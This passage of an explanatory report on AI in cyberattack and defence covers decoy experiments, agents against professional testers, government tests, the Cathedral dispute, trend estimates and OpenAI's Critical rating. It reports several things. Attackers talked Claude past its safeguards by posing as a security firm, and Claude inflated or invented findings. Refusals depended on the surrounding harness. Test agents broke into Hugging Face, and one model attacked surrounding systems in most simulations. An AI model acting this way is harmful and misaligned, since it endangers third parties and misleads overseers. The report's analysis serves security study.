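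Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested whether decoys add anything once the defender has fixed the real weakness. A small language-model agent stole records in all 20 runs against an unprotected service. The agent failed in all 20 runs after Ghifiardi removed the leak that made this possible, and in all 20 runs when a fake password replaced the leak. The decoy prevented no additional thefts, but it identified the attacker in 19 of the 20 runs, and the system then cut off the attacker's access.

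These findings are compatible with those of Roh and colleagues, because Ghifiardi knew which weakness to remove, whereas Roh and colleagues' defence had to protect applications with unknown weaknesses. Decoys are more likely to prevent a break-in when the defender doesn't know what to fix. But Ghifiardi's experiment used one simple service and a model with only 4 billion parameters, so a more capable attacker might have found another way in.

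In a separate trial, a legitimate AI agent also used a decoy password it came across, even though it already had the correct one, and lost its access. As more organisations let AI agents use their systems, a triggered decoy will become weaker evidence of an intruder.

### Whether AI favours attackers

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders because defenders can't automate as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Automated tools suit attacks, he reasoned, because an attack has a clear sign of success, while it is often unclear whether a defensive measure has worked. A mistaken defensive action can also shut down the systems it was supposed to protect, whereas a failed attack may achieve nothing. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action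 and answer for it.

The experiments include several examples of what worries Chismon. Defenders made 30 servers unreachable to protect them, and an automatic response cut off a legitimate agent. On the company range, the smaller defender model locked itself out of its own machine and could do nothing for the rest of the session. The stopping problem makes the argument more exact, since a larger penalty for false alarms raises the certainty a defender needs before acting, a threshold that an attacker who is willing to fail doesn't have.

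Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues make the strongest opposing case. They argue that attackers do better and better against a fixed practice network because only the attacker is improving. When both sides use AI, each new model also strengthens the defence. The defender starts with a map of the network, administrative access and the monitoring records, while the attacker has to discover everything. A single defender with access to every host stopped the attacker on both of the simpler networks, at a cost of only $1.31 to $6.41 in model use.

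*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) supports this case with 23 contests in which AI agents both attacked and defended. The defenders fixed 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. However, the difference was no longer statistically significant when a defence counted as successful only if it kept services running and prevented every intrusion. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but a non-significant difference in 23 contests doesn't show that the sides are equal. The stricter test is the relevant one for Chismon's argument because it counts the disruption that defenders cause. Commercial interest is another reason for caution, since the contests used agent software from Alias Robotics, which also led the range experiments and developed the smaller defender model.

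Chismon's argument is most convincing for decisions made during an attack, when there is little time to check whether a response will break something. It applies less to work done beforehand, when an organisation can have AI search for weaknesses, try each repair on a copy of the system and let a person approve the change. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, published with the NCSC, lists this kind of hardening among the ways AI could greatly improve defence. But the same search tools can help attackers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI for defence may shift the balance in unpredictable ways.

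Chismon also expects defenders to automate more over time, starting with low-risk uses such as summarising threat reports. The NCSC's framework sets out five criteria for assessing each possible use: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these criteria, Ghifiardi's response of suspending one user for 15 minutes is much easier to justify automating than blocking a whole network. Some organisations will not be able to do even this much. GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, told BCS, the British professional body for computing, that the biggest emerging risk is a divide between organisations that can use AI for defence and those that cannot.

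## Live networks: authorised tests and real intrusions

A live network has weaknesses that nobody planted for an experiment, and people depend on it. Testing one is risky because even a heavy scan can slow an essential service, so researchers need the owner's consent and close supervision. Intruders work without either, but they don't publish their methods or failures, so outsiders learn about them mostly from victims, governments and the companies whose models they used.

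### Professionals and agents on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professional testers and several AI agents attack the computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets, some 400 times as many hosts as The Last Ones. The university scanned it for vulnerabilities every month and set deadlines for fixing them. Every participant received an account with a student's permissions, so this test, like those on AISI's ranges, began with some access.

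The Stanford-led researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work over up to four days. They also tested six existing agent set-ups and two versions of a system they had built. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

Each participant's score was the sum of

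technical complexity + severity

over all the weaknesses they found. Severity ranged from 1 point for a minor matter to 8 for a critical weakness. Technical complexity was *D* + *E* if the participant exploited the weakness and *D* − 0.2*E* if they only confirmed that it was there, where *D* rates how hard it was to find and *E* how hard it was to exploit. If both ratings were 5, exploiting the weakness would earn 10 points for complexity and confirming it would earn 4. This scoring rewards technical skill, whereas an ordinary penetration test gives priority to weaknesses that are easy to exploit.

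| Rank of 15 | Participant | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | Researchers' system, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
| 7 | Researchers' system, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 14 | Older research agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
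| 15 | Older research agent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed-model version of the researchers' system came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its ranking doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since the system also came second on severity alone and third on both technical complexity and the number of valid findings. The professional who came first had done a lot of reconnaissance before the official start, and without that participant the system would have won. But the ranking is based on a single run of each set-up, and the researchers say their samples were too small for reliable statistical tests.

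The harness mattered much more on the university network than on capture-the-flag puzzles. On a standard set of these puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in the researchers' system and 45.9% in the older research agent, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. On the university network, it scored 53.2 in their system and 19.4 in the older agent. The most likely reason is that a large network takes hours of sustained work. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and the older agent in just under two hours, while the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their time.

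The three set-ups missing from the table found nothing. One stalled while exploring the network. The other two, including Claude Code, refused the task, although the same models did not refuse when run in the researchers' system. Whether a model's safeguards protected the university therefore depended on the software around the model.

People and agents missed different things. The researchers' system could follow up several leads at once, whereas one of the best professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness reachable only through a graphical interface. The text-based system struggled with the interface, reported some minor faults on the same machine and moved on. Its reliance on text helped with an older server whose web page would not open in modern browsers. The professionals gave up on that server, but both versions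 of the system got in.

Lin and colleagues then tested the GPT-5 version on four weaknesses that people had found, giving it five different levels of hint for each. It found the target weakness in 8 of the 20 trials, and found each of the four at least once. They conclude that the system had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them, as Bouchari and colleagues also concluded from web puzzles. But each weakness had only one trial per hint level, and more help didn't reliably lead to more success. The system found one weakness when it knew only which host to look at, but missed it with the fullest hint.

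### False findings and cost

Two of the professionals' 71 findings were invalid, compared with two of the mixed-model version's 11 and five of the GPT-5 version's 11. In one case, the system reported that a default password had worked because the server's reply looked normal, but the server had sent the system back to the login page, which anyone looking at a screen would have noticed. The laboratory agents that acted on things they had never observed made the same kind of mistake.

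The scoring formula has no deduction for false findings, so the GPT-5 version finished above half of the professionals even though nearly half of its reports were wrong. A client would probably rank it lower, because someone has to check every report. False findings do less harm to an intruder, who can find out that a password is wrong by trying it. The exception is when the failed login alerts a defender.

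The paper's summary compares a cost of $18 an hour for some versions of the system with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour. If spending was even throughout each run, a valid finding cost about $66 with the mixed models and $30 with GPT-5, compared with an average of $87 for a professional at $60 an hour. On this estimate, the agents were cheaper per finding, but by less than the hourly comparison suggests. These figures exclude the cost of the people who checked the findings and of the researcher who watched every agent run and could stop it at any moment.

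The models in the study date from 2025, before any model had completed The Last Ones, so current ones would probably do better under the same conditions. Those conditions were lenient because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked. The study therefore shows how well agents find weaknesses on a large, untidy network, but provides little evidence of whether they could have done it unnoticed.

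### A search of AISI's own cloud platform

In July 2026, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* described a two-week exercise in which AISI used several leading models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. The target was a staging version, a separate copy that engineers use to try out changes. It had the same defences as the working platform but no real data. The exercise falls somewhere between a cyber range and a test on a live network, because the weaknesses had not been planted but the test didn't put anyone's work at risk.

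The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to see. One model found a five-step way to do this, using less than £150 worth of tokens. AISI's engineers had not known about the weakness and thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it. They have since fixed it. The result partly fills a gap left by Zero Energy, which has no cloud systems.

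The price covers the search by the model that found the attack, and AISI gives no success rate for repeated searches. The whole project used less than £1,000 worth of tokens, but neither figure includes staff time.

Staff time turned out to depend heavily on the method. The team tried three:

- A coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible weaknesses.
- An autonomous agent attacked the running system.
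- A security researcher directed a model interactively and approved each action.

Having the model read the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious weaknesses. Many of these weaknesses were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Some reports described the engineers' deliberate choices, and others described weaknesses that code elsewhere already protected against. Only the most experienced engineers could separate the valid reports from the rest, so this method took the most human time.

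The other two methods both found the five-step weakness. Testing a suspected weakness on the running system can settle whether it is real. The two methods' agreement also suggests that the model didn't need a person to direct it to find this weakness once engineers had set up the task.

AISI also checked whether its defences detected the autonomous agent. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agent's activity, so an organisation with only that system could have missed a similar intruder. A more advanced system flagged some of the activity as abnormal, including repeated attempts to obtain other credentials.

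### Tests on government networks

Governments have also tried AI on their own networks but have published far less about the results. Britain's Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot and then moved into live government systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities", according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Given AISI's experience with unfiltered reports, this count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues proved real.

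A US case shows how much a finding can change when it is retold. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports an unnamed official's account to the Associated Press of an authorised exercise with US intelligence agencies. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that an AI tool had broken into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours, and attributed the information to the head of the National Security Agency.

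For this reason, Lin and colleagues gave exploited weaknesses a different score from those that were only confirmed. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public can't tell which version is right. Even the more modest version is significant, because classified systems should be among a government's best protected.

### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral said that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier. The agents got in through flaws in third-party software that Anthropic uses for administration and sales. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a draft report in which Cathedral says the agents reached data including meeting transcripts,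 salary details, job offers and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered some of its sales, human resources and IT systems. The company said these systems held some business contact details and basic account records, but that Cathedral never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models. A spokesperson said that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic shut off the access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

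The two companies also disagree about whether Cathedral stayed within its permission. The test was part of a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws and report them. Anthropic says Cathedral didn't fully follow the programme's rules or accurately disclose everything it had done, and that it exaggerated the national security implications. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, as good research practice requires. It sees the result as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations.

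A published programme authorises only the testing that its rules cover. In May 2026, Anthropic's disclosure policy excluded any system owned, operated or controlled by a third party, including a service provider, and directed researchers to that party's own rules instead. If the same exclusion applied in October, permission to test Anthropic would not have extended to its suppliers' systems. The British guidance on commissioned tests requires explicit consent from suppliers. Cathedral says it notified the suppliers whose software it exploited, but this does not show that they had consented. Neither side has named the software, so outsiders can't tell who controlled the machines it ran on.

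The figure of 12 hours is uncertain too. Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours may cover only the part of the effort that worked. It is also unclear whether the agents or their operators decided to switch to suppliers' software. That decision could have been the most important one in the test, because laboratory agents often had trouble abandoning a line of attack that wasn't working.

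The *Washington Post*, which first reported the dispute, asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's report. According to 凤凰网科技's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said the risk from connected outside software was common to many companies, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

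Both companies have an interest in how the public sees the episode. Cathedral sells AI security tools to businesses and the US government, and Anthropic has a reputation for caution to protect. Even so, both agree that Cathedral used AI agents to enter internal systems at a leading AI developer through the kind of software that most large companies use.

### An espionage campaign run largely by a model

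In September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using its model Claude to break into other organisations. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed intrusions at only a handful of them.

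Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. People chose the targets and intervened at a few important points, for example to decide whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it. The attackers had persuaded Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the American law firm Paul, Weiss. A model has no easy way to check whether a network's owner has agreed to a test.

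Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally invented results. It reported login details that didn't work and described publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The false findings on the university network suggest this problem was not specific to one model or one group of attackers.

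Other security specialists criticised Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the technology site Ars Technica that he found it hard to believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Critics also questioned how useful so much automation was if most of the attacks failed.

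Tentler's objection is much weaker now. Models have since completed whole attacks on AISI's ranges without human help, which makes it more plausible that an earlier model carried out most of the campaign with some help. Beaumont's objection still stands, because a test in 2026 can't confirm what happened in 2025. The low success rate is a fair criticism of the campaign's effectiveness, but a spy may consider a few intrusions into important organisations worth 30 attempts.

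### Attacks recorded in 2026

For most of 2026, officials had more evidence that AI was finding vulnerabilities than that attackers were exploiting them. In September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of vulnerabilities, according to Martin's report on the NCSC's annual review.

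On 24 November, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that organisations in several sectors have reported incidents involving agent software "originally designed for red teaming", meaning authorised imitation of an attacker. Attackers combine this software with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illicit resellers. The most common of these systems was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

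The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploit. AI makes the attacks faster, cheaper, more thorough and more persistent. The agency thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, but the agency warned that future systems might be stealthier.

This is very different from the original research that AISI saw in its newest range, but the two accounts don't conflict. AISI tested OpenAI's most capable models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Most attackers don't have access to a model like that with its safeguards off, and they don't need one while organisations leave familiar weaknesses unfixed.

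On 5 December, the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning extends the British observations to systems whose failure could endanger the public. Evidence of targeting doesn't show how often the attackers got in.

The change in tone between September and December may reflect a sudden wave of attacks, but the NCSC gave no figures for the rise, and the earlier statements concerned a different quantity. If attackers made 1,000 attacks every month and the share using AI agents rose from 5% to 20%, AI-assisted attacks would quadruple from 50 to 200 while the total stayed the same. A count of AI-assisted attacks therefore doesn't show whether attackers have become more active or changed tools.

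The number of software flaws that attackers exploit can rise even when the share they exploit stays the same. The security company VulnCheck found that this share had stayed near 1.4% of recorded flaws, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). But more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. If the share was the same in both years, the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

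Even that increase doesn't measure the number of attacks. A flaw counts as exploited once, whether attackers use it against one organisation or thousands. If they use AI to exploit old weaknesses more often, as the NCSC describes, the percentage may not change. It could also rise later, because attackers have had little time to use the most recently discovered flaws.

Some AI-driven intrusions in 2026 involved no hostile operator. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that some models had reached real systems during security evaluations.

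### What case reports leave out

Reports of successful attacks seldom include the number of attempts. Assuming independent outcomes, an agent that succeeds against 1% of organisations has a 95% chance of at least one success if it attacks 300, while an agent that succeeds against half has a 97% chance after attacking only five. Either could produce the same news story about one victim, but the second agent is far more dangerous to any particular organisation. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign is unusually informative because it gives an approximate number of targets. If "a handful" means four, the attackers got into about 13% of the targets.

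Interpreting a success rate also requires knowing how often similar attackers succeed without AI. If the same group could have entered the same four organisations by hand, Claude saved it labour but did not give it access it could not otherwise have gained. That saving could still matter a great deal, because the group could then attack more organisations with the same staff. Lin and colleagues could compare agents with people directly because both attacked the same network under similar conditions, but nobody can rerun a real espionage campaign without the AI.

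Public cases are not a representative sample either. A developer can detect only some of the misuse of its own models, and none of the misuse of others. Anthropic's *Security* page, for example, lists a September 2026 report on eight months of operations that the company identified and disrupted. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no record with any developer. Victims may not know that an attacker used AI, and they are more likely to notice a noisy agent than a quiet one, so published cases probably overrepresent clumsy attackers. After an official warning, victims may also look harder for signs of AI, which would raise the number of reports even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

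The share of an operation that a model carries out is a poor measure of how much the model depends on people. If people perform only five of an attack's 1,000 actions, the attack is 99.5% automated, but it might fail without those five if they include choosing a vulnerable target and abandoning a hopeless route. A model can also raise its share by running hundreds of routine scans, without becoming any more independent.

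The direct way to measure the human contribution is to run the same attack with and without people, roughly as AISI did on its cloud platform. Intruders have no reason to publish such a comparison. A developer's records contain the attackers' requests to its model and the model's replies, but not the attackers' planning among themselves or their work with other tools. Any estimate of how much of an intrusion was automated therefore depends partly on guesses about work the developer never saw.

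## Growth rates, official assessments and developers' risk thresholds

Reports of attacks arrive late and leave out most failures, so governments and AI developers judge how fast models are improving at cyberattacks mainly from tests, which they can repeat on each new model. The results affect what governments advise and whom developers allow to use their strongest models.

### How researchers estimate a time horizon

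To estimate a model's time horizon, researchers establish how long each task takes a human expert, run the model on all the tasks, and fit a curve to its success rates, which usually fall as the tasks get longer. METR uses a curve of the form

*S*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time for a task and *k* determines how steeply success falls. When *t* = *T*, the formula gives ½, so *T* is the model's 50% horizon. For 80% success, (*t*/*T*)^*k* must equal ¼. If *k* is 1, the 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of *T*, about the ratio that METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

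To measure growth, researchers take the horizon of the leading model at each date and fit an exponential curve:

*H*(*m*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*D*).

Here *m* is the number of months since the start and *D* is the doubling time.

AISI applies this approach to self-contained hacking tasks that would take an expert up to 12 hours. Its main figures are for the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which it estimated at 16 minutes of expert time for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If *k* were 1, that model's 50% horizon would be about an hour.

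AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. If all the human times were 50% too high, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the times for long tasks were too high, progress would look faster than it is. AISI has few human timings for its six longest tasks, so an error of that kind is possible.

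AISI also limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, one fortieth of the largest budget on The Last Ones, so that it can compare models over time. The limit lowers every horizon, but it could raise or lower the measured growth rate. It leaves out the extra benefit that newer models get from large budgets, which lowers measured growth. But a model that does the same work with fewer tokens gets further before it reaches the limit, so some of the measured growth may come from efficiency.

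### A trend that newer models overtook

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had reduced the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first models that reason before answering appeared. This revision raises the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

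Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a horizon would take about 26 months to grow from 16 minutes to 12 hours. Mythos Preview came out roughly six months after Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it completed all six of AISI's longest tasks in every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them in every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The comparison is rough, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line, but that could hardly explain a jump this large. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

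The method needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. Suppose a model completes a 12-hour task ten times out of ten, and *k* is 1. If its 50% horizon were 48 hours, it would have an 80% chance of succeeding on each attempt and an 11% chance of succeeding on all ten. A horizon of 480 hours would fit the result better, and 4,800 hours better still. The result therefore puts no upper limit on the horizon and can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't estimate horizons.

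Longer tasks would solve this, but timing three experts on each of ten 100-hour tasks would take 3,000 hours of skilled work. AISI's ranges contain longer attacks, but too few to fit a curve.

METR's data are the closest comparison. AISI calculated from them that 80% horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR had estimated seven months for the period since 2019, using 50% horizons. The 4.2-month figure is close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months, which makes it less likely that AISI's result is peculiar to its tasks. It is only partly independent confirmation, though, because METR tested many of the same models with a similar method and measured a broader skill. A flaw in the method, such as using human completion time to measure difficulty for AI, could affect both estimates.

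### How far behind open-weight models are

A developer can restrict access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. Access controls can therefore keep an ability out of general circulation only until open-weight models match the leading ones.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated this delay at six to seven months for cybersecurity. AISI's reporting suggests four to six months, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four months behind has a horizon a little over half as long as the leader's, and a model seven months behind has a horizon just over a third as long.

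OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first of the two models to solve Zero Energy, on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent one would appear between January and April 2027. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability sometime in 2027, which allows for a longer delay. These dates are uncertain because average scores can hide a weakness on long attacks, as with GLM-5.2, which stalled on The Last Ones.

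### Moonshot's filtered training data

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights could try to keep the model from learning to carry out cyberattacks. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released a week after Epoch AI's estimate. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%.

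Without the filter, the new model would have scored 57.5 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The filter removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth of the gain. It looks more effective when measured by failures, because the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the filtered model would be far more useful to an attacker than its predecessor, at least on tasks like those in the test.

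The obvious explanation is that attack skill largely follows from general ability. A model that can read unfamiliar code, work out why a program fails and keep track of a long task can use the same skills to find security weaknesses. The similar doubling times for software and hacking tasks fit this explanation. If it is right, filtering can delay the skill but can't keep it out of a model that is good at programming, and the problem will grow as general ability improves.

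Other explanations fit the figures too. The filter may have missed a lot, because ordinary programming discussions, bug reports and repair notes contain much of the same knowledge. The model may also have picked up some of the filtered knowledge from text that other AI models wrote. Or the test may have been too easy to show the loss, since general skill might be enough for familiar weaknesses, while harder attacks might depend more on the material that Moonshot removed.

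The comparison with the predecessor is a poor guide to the cause because much else will have changed between the two models. To separate the explanations, a developer could train otherwise identical models with increasingly strict filters and test them on tasks of varying difficulty. Attack scores should stop falling once the filter has removed the specialised material if general ability is the source, but should keep falling as the filter gets stricter if leaks are the source. One pair of scores on one test can't show which would happen. It also can't show whether the loss would last, since anyone with the weights can train the model further.

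### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy on which dangerous abilities require which safeguards. Its highest level for cybersecurity is called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
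- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI put at this level. Earlier, the company had said only that it could not rule this level out, given strong preliminary results. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that these two were its most capable models yet for cybersecurity tasks, so the evidence that GPT-6 Astra crossed the threshold should also apply to GPT-6.2 Astra.

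OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives that evidence in detail:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 22 components similar to those in OpenAI's own systems, all but one with previously unknown flaws | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| 262 programs to analyse without their source code, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Irregular: 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 86 solved | 34 solved |
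| Irregular: ten long attack scenarios, average success rate | 59% | 27% |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected the score was inflated. On one task, the model failed to use the flaw it had been given but succeeded by recalling a different one from its training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two more previously unknown flaws during the test.

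In the most demanding tests, OpenAI's experts set the model a goal, then supervised it for safety without offering ideas. In 29 hours, it found previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and the model adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. These are elapsed times, and up to 64 agents could work in parallel, so the total agent time may have been much longer.

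Whether this satisfies the condition about unknown flaws depends on what counts as "many". One browser and one operating system are important targets, because billions of people rely on such software, but they are only two. Irregular's results extend the evidence to phones and cloud databases, yet the model solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI had to make a judgement, and it had good reason to be cautious. Rating a model too high causes the company some delay and annoys customers, but rating it too low could give criminals a dangerous tool.

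AISI's Zero Energy result is mainly relevant to the other condition, about complete attacks, because the models received only a goal and had no planted route. The result also comes from a government body with no product to sell. But someone who thinks a hardened target must have defenders on duty could reasonably say that no model has yet met the complete-attack condition in public. The rating doesn't depend on resolving that disagreement, since either condition is enough.

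### Who may use the models

OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if it judges that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and stricter rules apply from the development stage. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first allowed only a small group of testers to do advanced security work, and planned to give other defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, ordinary users could use the model at launch to check code for security problems, but not to create attacks.

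The limits depend partly on the model's refusals. In tests using requests designed to bypass the models' training, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Separate filters, tighter limits on suspicious accounts and monitoring should catch some of these requests. Refusals can also weaken from one model to the next. The GPT-6.2 models were less resistant to requests designed to bypass their training in some tests, and OpenAI adjusted what they refuse before release.

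In November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find exploitable flaws, develop fixes and stay within the scope a researcher sets. Only authorised security researchers can use it, according to *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026). Vetting users partly makes up for the model's inability to check that a test is authorised, but it doesn't help if a vetted user lies about a target or loses control of their account.

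Restricting who can use a model also doesn't stop the model from exceeding its instructions. In 2026, agents taking a hacking test for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve its security, then built a simulation of the situation. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI later added that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

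### The NCSC's forecast to 2028

Governments have to plan for attackers who use any model, including ones that no developer controls. Around the time of its annual review in November 2026, the NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of AI-assisted threats up to 2028. In the review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but "highly likely" to make them faster, more efficient and able to operate at larger scale. British intelligence analysts' standard scale defines "highly likely" as a probability of roughly 80 to 90%.

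The most widely reported warning concerned critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and electricity and water supplies. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that Britain should be prepared for such an attack within that time, and that China is probably the country best equipped to carry one out. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, describes an attack using AI malware by 2028 as likely, which is a different claim because advice to prepare for an attack doesn't give its probability.

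The strength of the agency's forecast depends on what counts as an AI-powered attack. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said hostile states were linked to 200 cyberattacks on British infrastructure in five months. At that rate there would be 960 in two years. Even if AI had only a 1% chance of playing a serious part in each attack, independently of the others, at least one such attack would be almost certain. The forecast is much bolder if it means an attack that does serious damage and would have failed without AI.

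Horne expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in old technology on a large scale. The NCSC's announcement, *Cyber chief*, blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. On this view, the danger comes more from automated attackers that can keep searching until they find every system an organisation has neglected than from new kinds of attack.

### The advice of 1 December

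The NCSC responded to AISI's Zero Energy results the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies, the agency thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet government-backed security standards. It also warns against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation. Break-ins would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if someone responds in time.

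The advice has three priorities, in order:

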